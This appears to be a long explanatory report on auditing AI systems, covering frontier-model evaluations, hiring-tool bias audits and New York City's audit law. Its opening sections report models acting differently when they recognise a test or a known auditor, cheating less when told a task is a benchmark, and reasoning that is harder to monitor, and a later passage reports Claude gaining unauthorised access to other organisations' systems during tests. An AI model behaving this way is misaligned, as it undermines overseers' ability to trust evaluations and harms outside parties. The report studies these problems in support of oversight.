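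A model can consider that it is being tested and reject the idea, or conclude that it is being tested and carry on as usual, so this figure doesn't mean that the model behaved differently in 96% of runs. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a stricter measure that Anthropic used in its own audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for examining the model's internal computations reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored how much awareness of a test had affected the model's behaviour. The score was high for 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the behaviour had changed. An auditor needs to know whether the model became more or less careful, and by how much.

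### How awareness changes the results

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's written reasoning. The model acted covertly more often when they removed passages in which it recognised a test, and less often when they inserted such passages. This suggests that the model's good behaviour partly depended on recognising the test.

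peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt also stated that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same statement barely affected the previous version, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This was a quick, tentative experiment on one task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, so its low rate of cheating on obvious tests of honesty may be misleading.

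Awareness can also make a model look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated had no significant effect, but telling it the correct or incorrect purpose of the test moved its results substantially in opposite directions.

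These findings are more consistent than they first appear, because the sentence that peralice added revealed both that the benchmark was a test and what it measured. What a model infers about a test's purpose may therefore matter more than whether it detects the test. Auditors have to compare test results with real use, rather than assume that a test makes the model look better than it is and discount the results. OpenAI could make this comparison because it held records of both.

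### When the model recognises the auditor

A model's behaviour may depend on who is asking as well as on the test. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues examined this in *User awareness in frontier models*, a study published in August 2026 by the non-profit lab Transluce. They gave Claude the same tasks under 280 user identities: 70 well-known people in AI, 70 unknown people at the same organisations, 70 celebrities from other fields, and 70 invented ordinary Americans, who served as the baseline. The model received each user's name, occupation and email address through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which normally gives the model the user's account email address.

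The tasks were unrelated to the user's identity. The model had to predict what it would do in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade a chatbot's answers, and respond to requests that might be harmful. In one dilemma, it had to decide whether to give a food voucher to a starving person who wasn't on the approved list, then state how sure it was that it would act that way.

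Claude's confidence in its predicted conduct averaged 1.4 percentage points lower with well-known AI figures than with ordinary users. Its estimated chance of solving a problem was 1.5 points lower, and its grades were 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. It refused outright about as often with both groups.

Some individuals had much larger effects. Claude's confidence in its conduct fell by 5 points with Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic. Claude responded suspiciously to borderline requests 7.3 points less often when they came from Askell, and 14 points more often when they came from the linguist Emily Bender. These results reflect what the model learned in training, not anything the two had done.

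The effect also appeared in models other than Claude. Of 24 models from six families, 22 were less confident with Askell than with ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16 of them. In a test of all 280 users on another model, GLM-5.2, AI safety researchers again had some of the largest effects, but Askell ranked only 45th. An auditor therefore can't avoid the problem by using one list of names for every model.

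An auditor also can't reliably detect it by reading the model's written reasoning. The older GLM-4.6 mentioned the user's identity in 64% of its reasoning and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30%. The latest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3%, though Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 63%. AISI's tests also suggest that written reasoning is becoming a less complete record. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any steps, while earlier models could manage only six-minute problems. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on AISI's tests, found that some properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening faster than expected.

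Zhong and colleagues mostly measured how models tend to respond to fixed prompts, rather than how well they perform in critical tasks. In pilot tests, several tasks with more clear-cut answers showed no effect. The study is therefore no reason to discard earlier audits of hiring tools. But an auditor who uses an account at a well-known safety organisation may get different answers from an ordinary customer. Many safety tests also use invented names and companies, so they can't show how a model treats real people it recognises.

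Auditors can check whether a system treats them differently by repeating part of the audit from an ordinary account, with the same prompts and settings, and comparing the results. They can also check whether signs of a test change its behaviour by running one version with an obviously artificial scenario and another with realistic files and names. If the results differ, the auditor should report both sets. Matching results don't rule out a problem, because the model might have recognised the test both times.

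Samples of real use avoid this last problem. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors need to observe a model when it doesn't detect that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that random samples of real conversations don't let auditors anticipate new problems. An audit of a widely used model therefore needs records of real use to measure how it behaves now and artificial tests to look for what it might do in future. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a similar combination of fixed tests, monitoring of real use and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI already has records of real use, but an outside auditor has to get them from the company or from users who agree to share their conversations.

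## Outside auditors invited in by the company

Some companies let outside auditors see their code, internal documents or records of real use, and some also pay for the audit. The company then has a say in what the auditor examines and what the public hears. Pymetrics, an American company that screened job applicants, gave outside auditors access twice. The first group found that its software applied a fairness test correctly. The second found large racial gaps in the software's recommendations, which can be consistent with the first finding.

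### The code audit of pymetrics

Pymetrics measured applicants' traits, such as trust and willingness to take risks, by having them play online games based on psychological experiments. For each job, the employer had some of its best employees, typically 50 to 100, play the same games. Pymetrics then trained a model to distinguish those employees from other players in its database, and recommended applicants who played like the employees.

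A model trained this way can reproduce the make-up of an employer's workforce. Pymetrics therefore tested each model before launching it, using a "bias group" of usually more than 10,000 past players who had stated their race and gender. If the impact ratio for any racial or gender group fell below 0.8, the company retrained the model or abandoned it.

In 2020 pymetrics paid Northeastern University to check this claim. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes the terms. It was a second-party audit, but the auditors had unusual freedom under the contract. The company paid the university the full amount as a grant before seeing any findings. The auditors kept their tests secret from the company and could publish unfavourable results after giving it 30 days to fix any problem. They also put the contract and budget online. Only source code, data and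 internal manuals stayed confidential.

The scope was much narrower. The auditors agreed in advance not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule and not to test combinations of groups, such as Black women. They also did not examine whether the games predict job performance, or the yearly checks that pymetrics said it ran on models already in use.

The main evidence was eight "notebooks", files of code that pymetrics' staff ran step by step to build a model. One was a blank template, and the other seven came from completed client work. Pymetrics itself chose five of those seven at random. Only one notebook came with its data. The auditors used this material to answer five questions.

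| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly? | Yes, for five racial and ethnic groups and two genders |
| Do the models use race or gender as an input? | No |
| Can a client get a biased model past the test by supplying misleading employee data? | The auditors tried and failed |
| Can a careless or dishonest employee release an untested model? | The software allows it, but a colleague has to review the work and a checklist of more than 100 questions |
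| Does the way pymetrics fills in missing game results distort the test? | Some groups had more missing results than others, but other ways of filling the gaps hardly changed the impact ratios |

Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to the limits they listed. They assumed that the company had given them genuine code and data, and they could not check directly whether the bias group resembled the people who would apply for any particular job. Pymetrics offered some reassuring figures and claimed to retest models on real applicants and replace any that failed, but the audit did not cover those retests.

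Four pymetrics employees co-wrote the published paper, which states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results. The auditors alone wrote a separate report for the company. That report, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues' *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, reaches the same verdict, but at the company's request the auditors removed the section on how pymetrics trained its models from the public version. The joint paper describes the training in less detail than the removed section, so readers can still follow the argument.

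### What happened to real applicants

The second group studied the recommendations themselves. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed about 4.2 million applications made between December 2018 and December 2022 for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics supplied the data and had 30 days to review the paper. The company could remove confidential information but not block publication. If the findings were negative, it could start fixing the problems at once and have the paper describe the fixes.

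Across all positions combined, Pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. The company's own researchers had published a similar result. Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, because people apply for particular jobs and the federal guidelines behind the rule call for comparing selection rates job by job. They counted adverse impact only if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

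Of the 772 positions where enough people had stated their race to assess the results for Black applicants, 82 (10.6%) showed adverse impact. These positions were popular, drawing 25.9% of all Black applicants' applications. If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants for them as often as the most favoured group, another 11,513 of the 39,986 applications would have succeeded. That is an average gap of about 29 percentage points, far larger than a narrow failure of the rule would produce.

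Totals can hide gaps of this size. In the invented example below, each group sends 100 applications to each of two jobs.

| | Group 1 selected | Group 2 selected | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.75 |
| Job B | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, yet the combined selection rates are equal because each group's advantage in one job cancels its disadvantage in the other. The pymetrics data was less symmetrical. Only four positions showed adverse impact against white applicants, so the many positions with small gaps or none probably did more to hide adverse impact in the total than cancellation did.

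Combined totals can also show a gap between groups when no individual job has one. Suppose 80% of applicants from each group are selected for job A and 40% for job B. If group 1 sends 150 applications to job A and 50 to job B, and group 2 does the reverse, the overall selection rates are 70% and 50%. The ratio is 0.71, although the two groups have equal selection rates within each job. In either case, an auditor of a company with many clients needs the figures for each job. This matters for New York City's audit law because its guidance appears to let vendors merge data from several employers.

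Testing hundreds of positions will produce some significant gaps by chance. Bommasani and colleagues corrected for this by keeping the expected share of false alarms to 5%, or about four of the 82 positions they flagged. Without the correction, they would have flagged 136. A bigger weakness is that about 60% of applicants had not stated their race. The researchers think this led them to undercount the affected positions, which is likely, since they had to leave out positions with too few answers. The people who did answer may also differ from those who did not, and nobody can tell from this data which way that would move the ratios.

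### Two audits, two questions

The Northeastern auditors checked whether pymetrics' code tested each model as the company claimed, while Bommasani and colleagues examined how the models had treated applicants. A model can pass a bias test on a balanced group of past players and still fail on the applicants for one warehouse or bank. The Northeastern auditors had warned in 2020 that the group used for bias testing might not be representative.

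Other explanations are possible. Bommasani and colleagues used a single cut-off for all positions, whereas pymetrics tested its models at two cut-offs and let clients choose their own. The company may also have replaced some failing models after its retests. Whatever the cause, an audit that included the retests could have looked for these gaps several years earlier, because pymetrics already held records on real applicants in 2020.

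Adverse impact justifies an investigation but does not by itself prove illegal discrimination, because an employer may be able to show that a test is necessary for the job. The data could not settle this because it did not show how well anyone would have done the job.

Because the researchers had records from many employers, they could also check whether the same people were rejected everywhere. Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor session could count against someone in several applications. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% were rejected for all four. If the four decisions had been independent, the average rejection rate of 42% would have produced a figure of about 3%. The paper's most prominent figure, that 4% of people with ten applications were rejected every time, is weaker evidence because only 522 people made exactly ten applications,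 and 4% of them is about 21 people.

Some repetition is natural, since a strong applicant should do well with several employers. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an experiment in which other researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, repeated rejection was no more common than chance would predict. But the researchers designed the applications to be about equally attractive, which removes the main reason for employers to agree with each other. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the repetition came from employers sharing one vendor.

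### HireVue and audit washing

Readers could judge the 2020 audit of pymetrics because its contract, scope and limits were public. HireVue, which sells video interviews and other job assessments, commissioned a much narrower audit around the same time. *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, published by the American think tank Brookings, compares the two.

HireVue hired Cathy O'Neil's firm, ORCAA, which read the company's documents on one assessment and concluded that the assessment met the legal standard for non-discrimination. For the rest of the audit, ORCAA talked with staff and outsiders about possible improvements. It did not cover the kinds of model most likely to give biased results. It also did not test HireVue's models or analyse its data, so it used none of the records of real decisions that O'Neil later recommended using.

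According to Brookings, HireVue misrepresented the audit in a press release and required anyone who wanted to read the report to sign a nondisclosure agreement. ORCAA's report acknowledged that it did not represent HireVue's models in general, but an employer who read the press release would have had trouble finding out how little ORCAA had examined.

Audit washing means using a weak or narrow audit to make a system look sound. It can happen even when the auditor is honest. A short review of documents can help a company improve, and Brookings gives HireVue's audit some credit for that, but it becomes audit washing when the company claims more than the auditor examined. Pymetrics, for example, could fairly say after 2020 that its code applied the four-fifths rule before launch, but claiming that the auditors had found its recommendations fair to applicants in every job would have been audit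 washing.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable generative models, also invite outsiders in, mostly to check claims about catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It gave eight linked claims to support its conclusion that the risk was low. They included that the models were unlikely to have strong abilities they could hide, that severe misalignment was very unlikely to have gone undetected in Anthropic's tests, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misbehaviour.

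In October, METR, the evaluator that had investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, published a review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but removed nothing. METR made minor changes after the company's comments but kept its conclusions.

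Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. This makes the agreement less reassuring than it seems, because capabilities grow with each generation of models, and if nothing else changes, that growth weakens the main reason for calling the risk low.

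Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have been too confident in the monitoring and had no way to know it.

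Like ORCAA, METR had read only what the company under review had written. But METR then published its criticisms, its sources and Anthropic's rights over the text, so readers could see how little evidence the agreement was based on.

### Evaluators inside the company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed much deeper access in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compared this with banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff, and committed Anthropic to giving evaluators this access whether or not its competitors did.

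In October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors, along with company hardware and desks, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). The report also says Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

Preparing evidence for an outsider had already proved useful. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while collecting material for METR, staff discovered a set of transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481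 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. METR did not find the fourth incident itself, but Anthropic might not have looked again if it had not been collecting material for METR.

### The objection that the evaluators are too close

Gyges (2026) answers the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with "No". METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff for the job, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

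The last point is the strongest. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors because it dislikes their findings, and the supervisors can order it to change. METR can criticise Anthropic in public, which puts some pressure on the company as long as it wants to be trusted, but METR can't stop a release.

The concern about numbers is also reasonable. Anthropic's wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for a second look. Six people spending one minute on each would need about 13 years of full-time work. Anthropic had Claude do the second look instead. An embedded team would also have to rely on AI for most of its reading, and the team itself would need to choose or check that AI to remain independent of the company's tools.

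METR's published work is some evidence against the claim of capture. Its October review was blunt. In November it published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the danger that AI could speed up AI research faster than people can manage. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, a finding that a captured evaluator would have had good reason to leave out. Yet in both reviews METR agreed with Anthropic on the conclusion that matters most to Anthropic's business, and an outsider can't tell whether an evaluator with weaker ties to the company would have done the same.

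### Redacted evidence

Secrecy about the evidence increased as auditors gained more access. On the same day as its second review, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The table compares METR's three publications.

| METR's publication | What METR saw | What Anthropic could do | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October review, on misalignment | The internal risk report only | Veto or redact | Nothing |
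| November review, on automated research | The private risk report and extensive other data | Redact non-public information | METR described every removal that mattered to its conclusions |
| November study of research speed | Extensive non-public data | Redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR had found most informative |

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any finding depended on the redacted material. It also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

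Anthropic's reason is fair, because details of how to automate AI research would be valuable to competitors and could increase the risk under study. Readers can also see from the list how much is missing. But they still can't check METR's reasoning, which matters more than usual here because METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise in which the company's board, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report. The public would receive a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions. Someone other than the auditor and the managers under audit would then see the evidence. This would help most where a regulator also had the power and expertise to act.

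### Levels of assurance

A company can describe both a three-week test and a three-year inspection as an "independent audit". To prevent this confusion, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much an audit of a frontier developer can rule out.

| Level | Length | Main access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, plus some internal information | Differences between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
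| 2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, safety documents, records of incidents, and interviews across the company | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to models and any system, decision or employee | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
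| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus surprise inspections and checks on computing hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of tests found no sign that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor could confirm that the company had reported its own test results accurately and followed its release procedure. The auditor would need to reach level 3 to state that the company had carried out no large training runs in secret.

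Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for every frontier developer and, soon, level 2 for the most advanced. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. They thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if investment began soon. They acknowledge that their cost estimates are very uncertain. Several contributors work for METR or other organisations that assess AI systems, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits, although the proposed rules would restrict those organisations too.

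METR's October review fell short of level 1 in one respect, because METR did not test a model. Its embedded team's access looks closer to level 2, or beyond it in places. Both could be described as "reviewed by METR", but stating their levels on the scale would let readers see the difference at once.

### Who pays the auditor

Brookings notes that the academics who did the thorough audit of pymetrics had other income, while the firm that did the thin audit of HireVue relied on such contracts for its income. Two cases can't show that dependence on a client explains the difference, and each company may have set the scope of its own audit.

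Because Pymetrics paid in advance, it could not withhold money after a bad result. But an auditor paid this way may still expect to lose the next contract, or its access, if its report is harsh. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to stop depending on money from the companies they audit, and called for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. At levels 3 and 4, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. Companies could, for example, contribute to a common fund whose managers choose the auditor.

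Their other rules come mostly from financial auditing:

- Lead auditors would hold no shares directly in the company, and everyone else on the team would disclose theirs.
- People who move between a developer and an auditor would have to wait before working on that developer's audits.
- Audit firms would keep audits separate from consulting and avoid relying on one client for much of their income.
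- Auditors would choose their own tests and measures, and would assume the worst if a company refused access without a good reason.

The rule on income is hard to apply in such a small industry. Other fields often limit the share of a firm's fees that can come from one client to 10% or 15%. An auditor whose only clients were six frontier developers paying equal fees would get almost 17% of its fees from each. It would need other clients, or the limit would have to be higher. A long waiting period would also exclude many of the people who understand these models best. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees work as subcontractors on narrow technical tasks if they did not lead the audit.

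Rules alone may not be enough. Brookings points out that financial auditors also fear for their reputation. When the payments company Wirecard collapsed, its auditor, Ernst & Young, faced heavy criticism for missing about $2 billion of alleged fraud. Discrimination by a hiring tool is harder to notice than a bankruptcy, since rejected applicants seldom learn why they were rejected, so an auditor who wrongly approves such a tool may never face any consequences. Brookings suggests government oversight and making auditors legally liable for negligent work. Brundage and colleagues want a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the American board that oversees auditors of public companies, but Brookings says that board has made little use of its powers.

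### The White House accord

American companies may soon create more demand for such audits. On 29 September 2026 the White House announced an agreement with AI developers that contained four commitments but no dates. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president presented it as a way of working with the companies instead of regulating them.

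*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the deadlines, which came in December, after a meeting between the government's AI task force and the six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

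The auditors are therefore due to start a month before the companies must have standards for them to check. That could help if the companies let the auditors criticise drafts of the standards. Otherwise the auditors may have to judge each company by rules it has just written for itself.

The pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that nothing requires the auditors to finish by a certain date. The deadline applies only to hiring an auditor, and a company could meet it with a contract as narrow as HireVue's or with access as broad as METR now has at Anthropic.

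## Audits required by law

Under the White House accord, each company can agree the scope of its audit with the auditor it hires. A law can instead fix the scope, specify who needs an audit and penalise anyone who doesn't get one. The fullest evidence on how such laws work comes from New York City's Local Law 144. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial software for hiring and promotion. The city began enforcing it in July 2023.

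### What New York City requires

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to assess job applicants, or employees seeking promotion, for work based at an office in New York City. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and explains its requirements in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). An independent auditor must have audited the tool within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

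Most of the audit is arithmetic. If the tool selects applicants, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of sex and race or ethnicity, such as Hispanic women. If the tool scores applicants, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample.

The median is a poor substitute for the threshold an employer uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a scored test, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The impact ratio for women is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 14 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.43, but the published audit would contain only the first figure.

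The law sets no pass mark and, according to the department's guidance, "does not require any specific actions based on the results". An employer may publish an impact ratio of 0.4 and continue to use the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The required calculations leave out age, disability and pregnancy.

Nobody has to approve the auditor. The auditor can't be an employee of the employer or the vendor, have a significant financial interest in either, or have helped develop or use the tool. But a vendor can hire an auditor for its own product, and employers who buy the product can publish the result. The employer is still responsible if no audit took place.

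According to *Null Compliance*, the law's designers expected publicity to lead applicants to avoid employers with unfair tools, and employers to demand better tools from vendors. This can work only if applicants can find an audit and learn from it how the employer's tool treats people like them.

### The employer decides whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the department's rules, a tool meets this test if an employer relies on its score, ranking or label alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

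The same software can therefore need an audit at one company and not at another. Suppose a test score counts for 40% of a decision. The employer needs an audit if two other criteria count for 30% each, but not if an interview counts for the other 60%, as long as the employer never uses the score to overrule the interviewer. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, from a law firm that advises employers, explains that companies fall outside the law if they give human managers the predominant role.

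The idea behind this is reasonable, since a score that recruiters barely consult does less harm than one that decides who gets an interview. But outsiders can't see how much weight a recruiter gives a score, and *Null Compliance* notes that the law has no formal procedure for challenging the employer's view.

Generative models make the boundary harder to apply. If a recruiter asks a chatbot to rank ten applicants, the ranking is one of the outputs the rules mention. If the chatbot instead writes a paragraph about each applicant, the employer could argue that this is not a "simplified output" of the kind the rules describe, even though an unenthusiastic paragraph can still keep someone from getting an interview.

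### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%).

These figures don't establish that most employers were breaking the law. An employer with no published audit might not have used such a tool, or might have decided that the law didn't cover its tool. It might still have been looking for an auditor, or might have posted its audit where the students couldn't find it. It might also have withheld the results of an audit on legal advice.

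The researchers call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no audit is breaking the law, because they don't know whether the law applies to it. They can count the employers that comply, but they can't calculate what share of the others is breaking the law.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish audit results, since a published gap between racial groups could help someone sue for discrimination. This reason is strongest for the employers with the worst results. At the maximum penalty of $1,500 a day, failing to publish would cost an employer $547,500 a year, assuming it counts as a single violation, but *Null Compliance* points out that a discrimination case can cost much more.

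This may be why nearly all the impact ratios the students found were above 0.8. The tools may also have treated groups fairly equally, at least by the law's measure. The published audits can't be used to separate these explanations, because employers chose whether to publish their audits.

### What the published audits contained

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for longer and examined the audits themselves. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations, containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry survey found that more than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications, though much of that software may fall outside the law.

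The search took hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no central collection. Employers and auditors often overwrote an old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. One report disappeared before the team had saved a proper copy. The team found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year for tools still in use.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier study, in which 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8, because a single report contains many ratios. The earlier study had 13 distinct reports, with an average of about 30 ratios each. If 4% of ratios fall below 0.8 at random, about 70% of reports with 30 ratios would contain at least one. Low ratios are therefore common in reports, and readers also need to know how many people a low ratio affects and whether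 it could be due to chance.

More than half of the audits also contained a ratio above 1, which should be impossible because the law compares each group with the group that the tool selects most often. Auditors had interpreted the comparison group differently, for example in whether they counted very small groups. The law lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, so many audits had no ratios for Native Hawaiians or American Indians.

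The data behind the ratios was a bigger problem. About 75% of the reports used records of real applicants and 16% used "test data", while the source was unclear for the rest. The law allows test data when an employer has too few real records, but the department has set no requirements for it. In some audits, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores favour no group, so the impact ratios will be close to 1 however the real tool behaves.

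Test data could provide good evidence if an auditor ran the real tool on matched résumés, as researchers have done with language models. The city could have required such a test without making audits impossible for new tools.

Auditors can also pool records from several employers that use the same tool. According to the department's guidance, an employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed some of its own data or is using the tool for the first time. The employers don't need to have been hiring for similar jobs.

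Pooled data can easily hide one employer's results. Suppose other employers contribute data on 5,000 applicants from each of two groups, and the tool selected 2,500 from the first group and 2,250 from the second, for an impact ratio of 0.90. Another employer then adds 50 applicants from each group, of whom the tool selected 30 from the first and 10 from the second. Its own ratio is 0.33, but the pooled ratio falls only to 0.89. That employer can publish 0.89 and comply with the law. Combining positions similarly hid wide gaps in the pymetrics data.

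Gerchick and colleagues found several reports on HireVue's tools, posted by different employers, that seemed to contain results from the same calculations. Pooling might explain this, but readers could rarely tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. The team also could not find the date of the tool's first use, which the law requires, in 86% of the audits, or the type of job in 62%.

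Auditors made confident claims despite these gaps. One report relied entirely on test data and showed every result as green on a traffic-light display. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic information for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. The law has no pass mark, so auditors can choose what a "pass" means, which makes audit washing easy.

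### What missing data can hide

In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not stated their race or sex. Auditors leave these applicants out of the selection rates and report only their number. In several audits, they outnumbered the applicants who had answered.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing answers could change the results. Suppose that n applicants are known to belong to a group, the tool selected s of them, and x more applicants are of unknown race. The group's true selection rate must lie within this range:

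s / (n + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

At both limits, all the unknown applicants belong to the group, but the tool rejected every one at the lower limit and selected every one at the upper limit.

For example, suppose the tool selected 50 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group, and another 50 applicants are of unknown race. The reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 50/150, or 33%, to 100/150, or 67%. If the most selected group has a rate of 60%, the reported impact ratio is 0.50/0.60 = 0.83, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. If that group's rate stays at 60%, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.56 to 1.11. A ratio above 1 would make the first group the most selected.

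By this method, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, because the unknown applicants probably don't all come from one group. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. The range still matters, because people who expect discrimination may be less willing to state their race, and nobody knows how much this affects the mix.

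An auditor could narrow the range by using the number of unknown applicants the tool selected, which the employer already has. If the tool selected 25 of the 50 in the example, the lowest possible selection rate for the group is 50/125, or 40%, because at most 25 rejected people can be added to the group. The highest is 75/125, or 60%. The impact ratio then lies between 0.67 and 1.00. This range is 40% narrower, but the auditor still can't tell whether the tool meets the four-fifths rule.

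The city requires the published summary to include the number of applicants whose race or sex is unknown, but not how many of them the tool selected. It also prohibits auditors from inferring applicants' race or sex. That rule is defensible because such guesses are often wrong, but it makes the missing count more valuable. Reporting that count would add one line to each table.

### The Comptroller's audit of the city

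The department has relied mainly on complaints to find violations. Rejected applicants seldom know which software an employer used, so few can complain. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement, from July 2023 to June 2025.

According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the system "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's telephone line for complaints, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one operator told the tester to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

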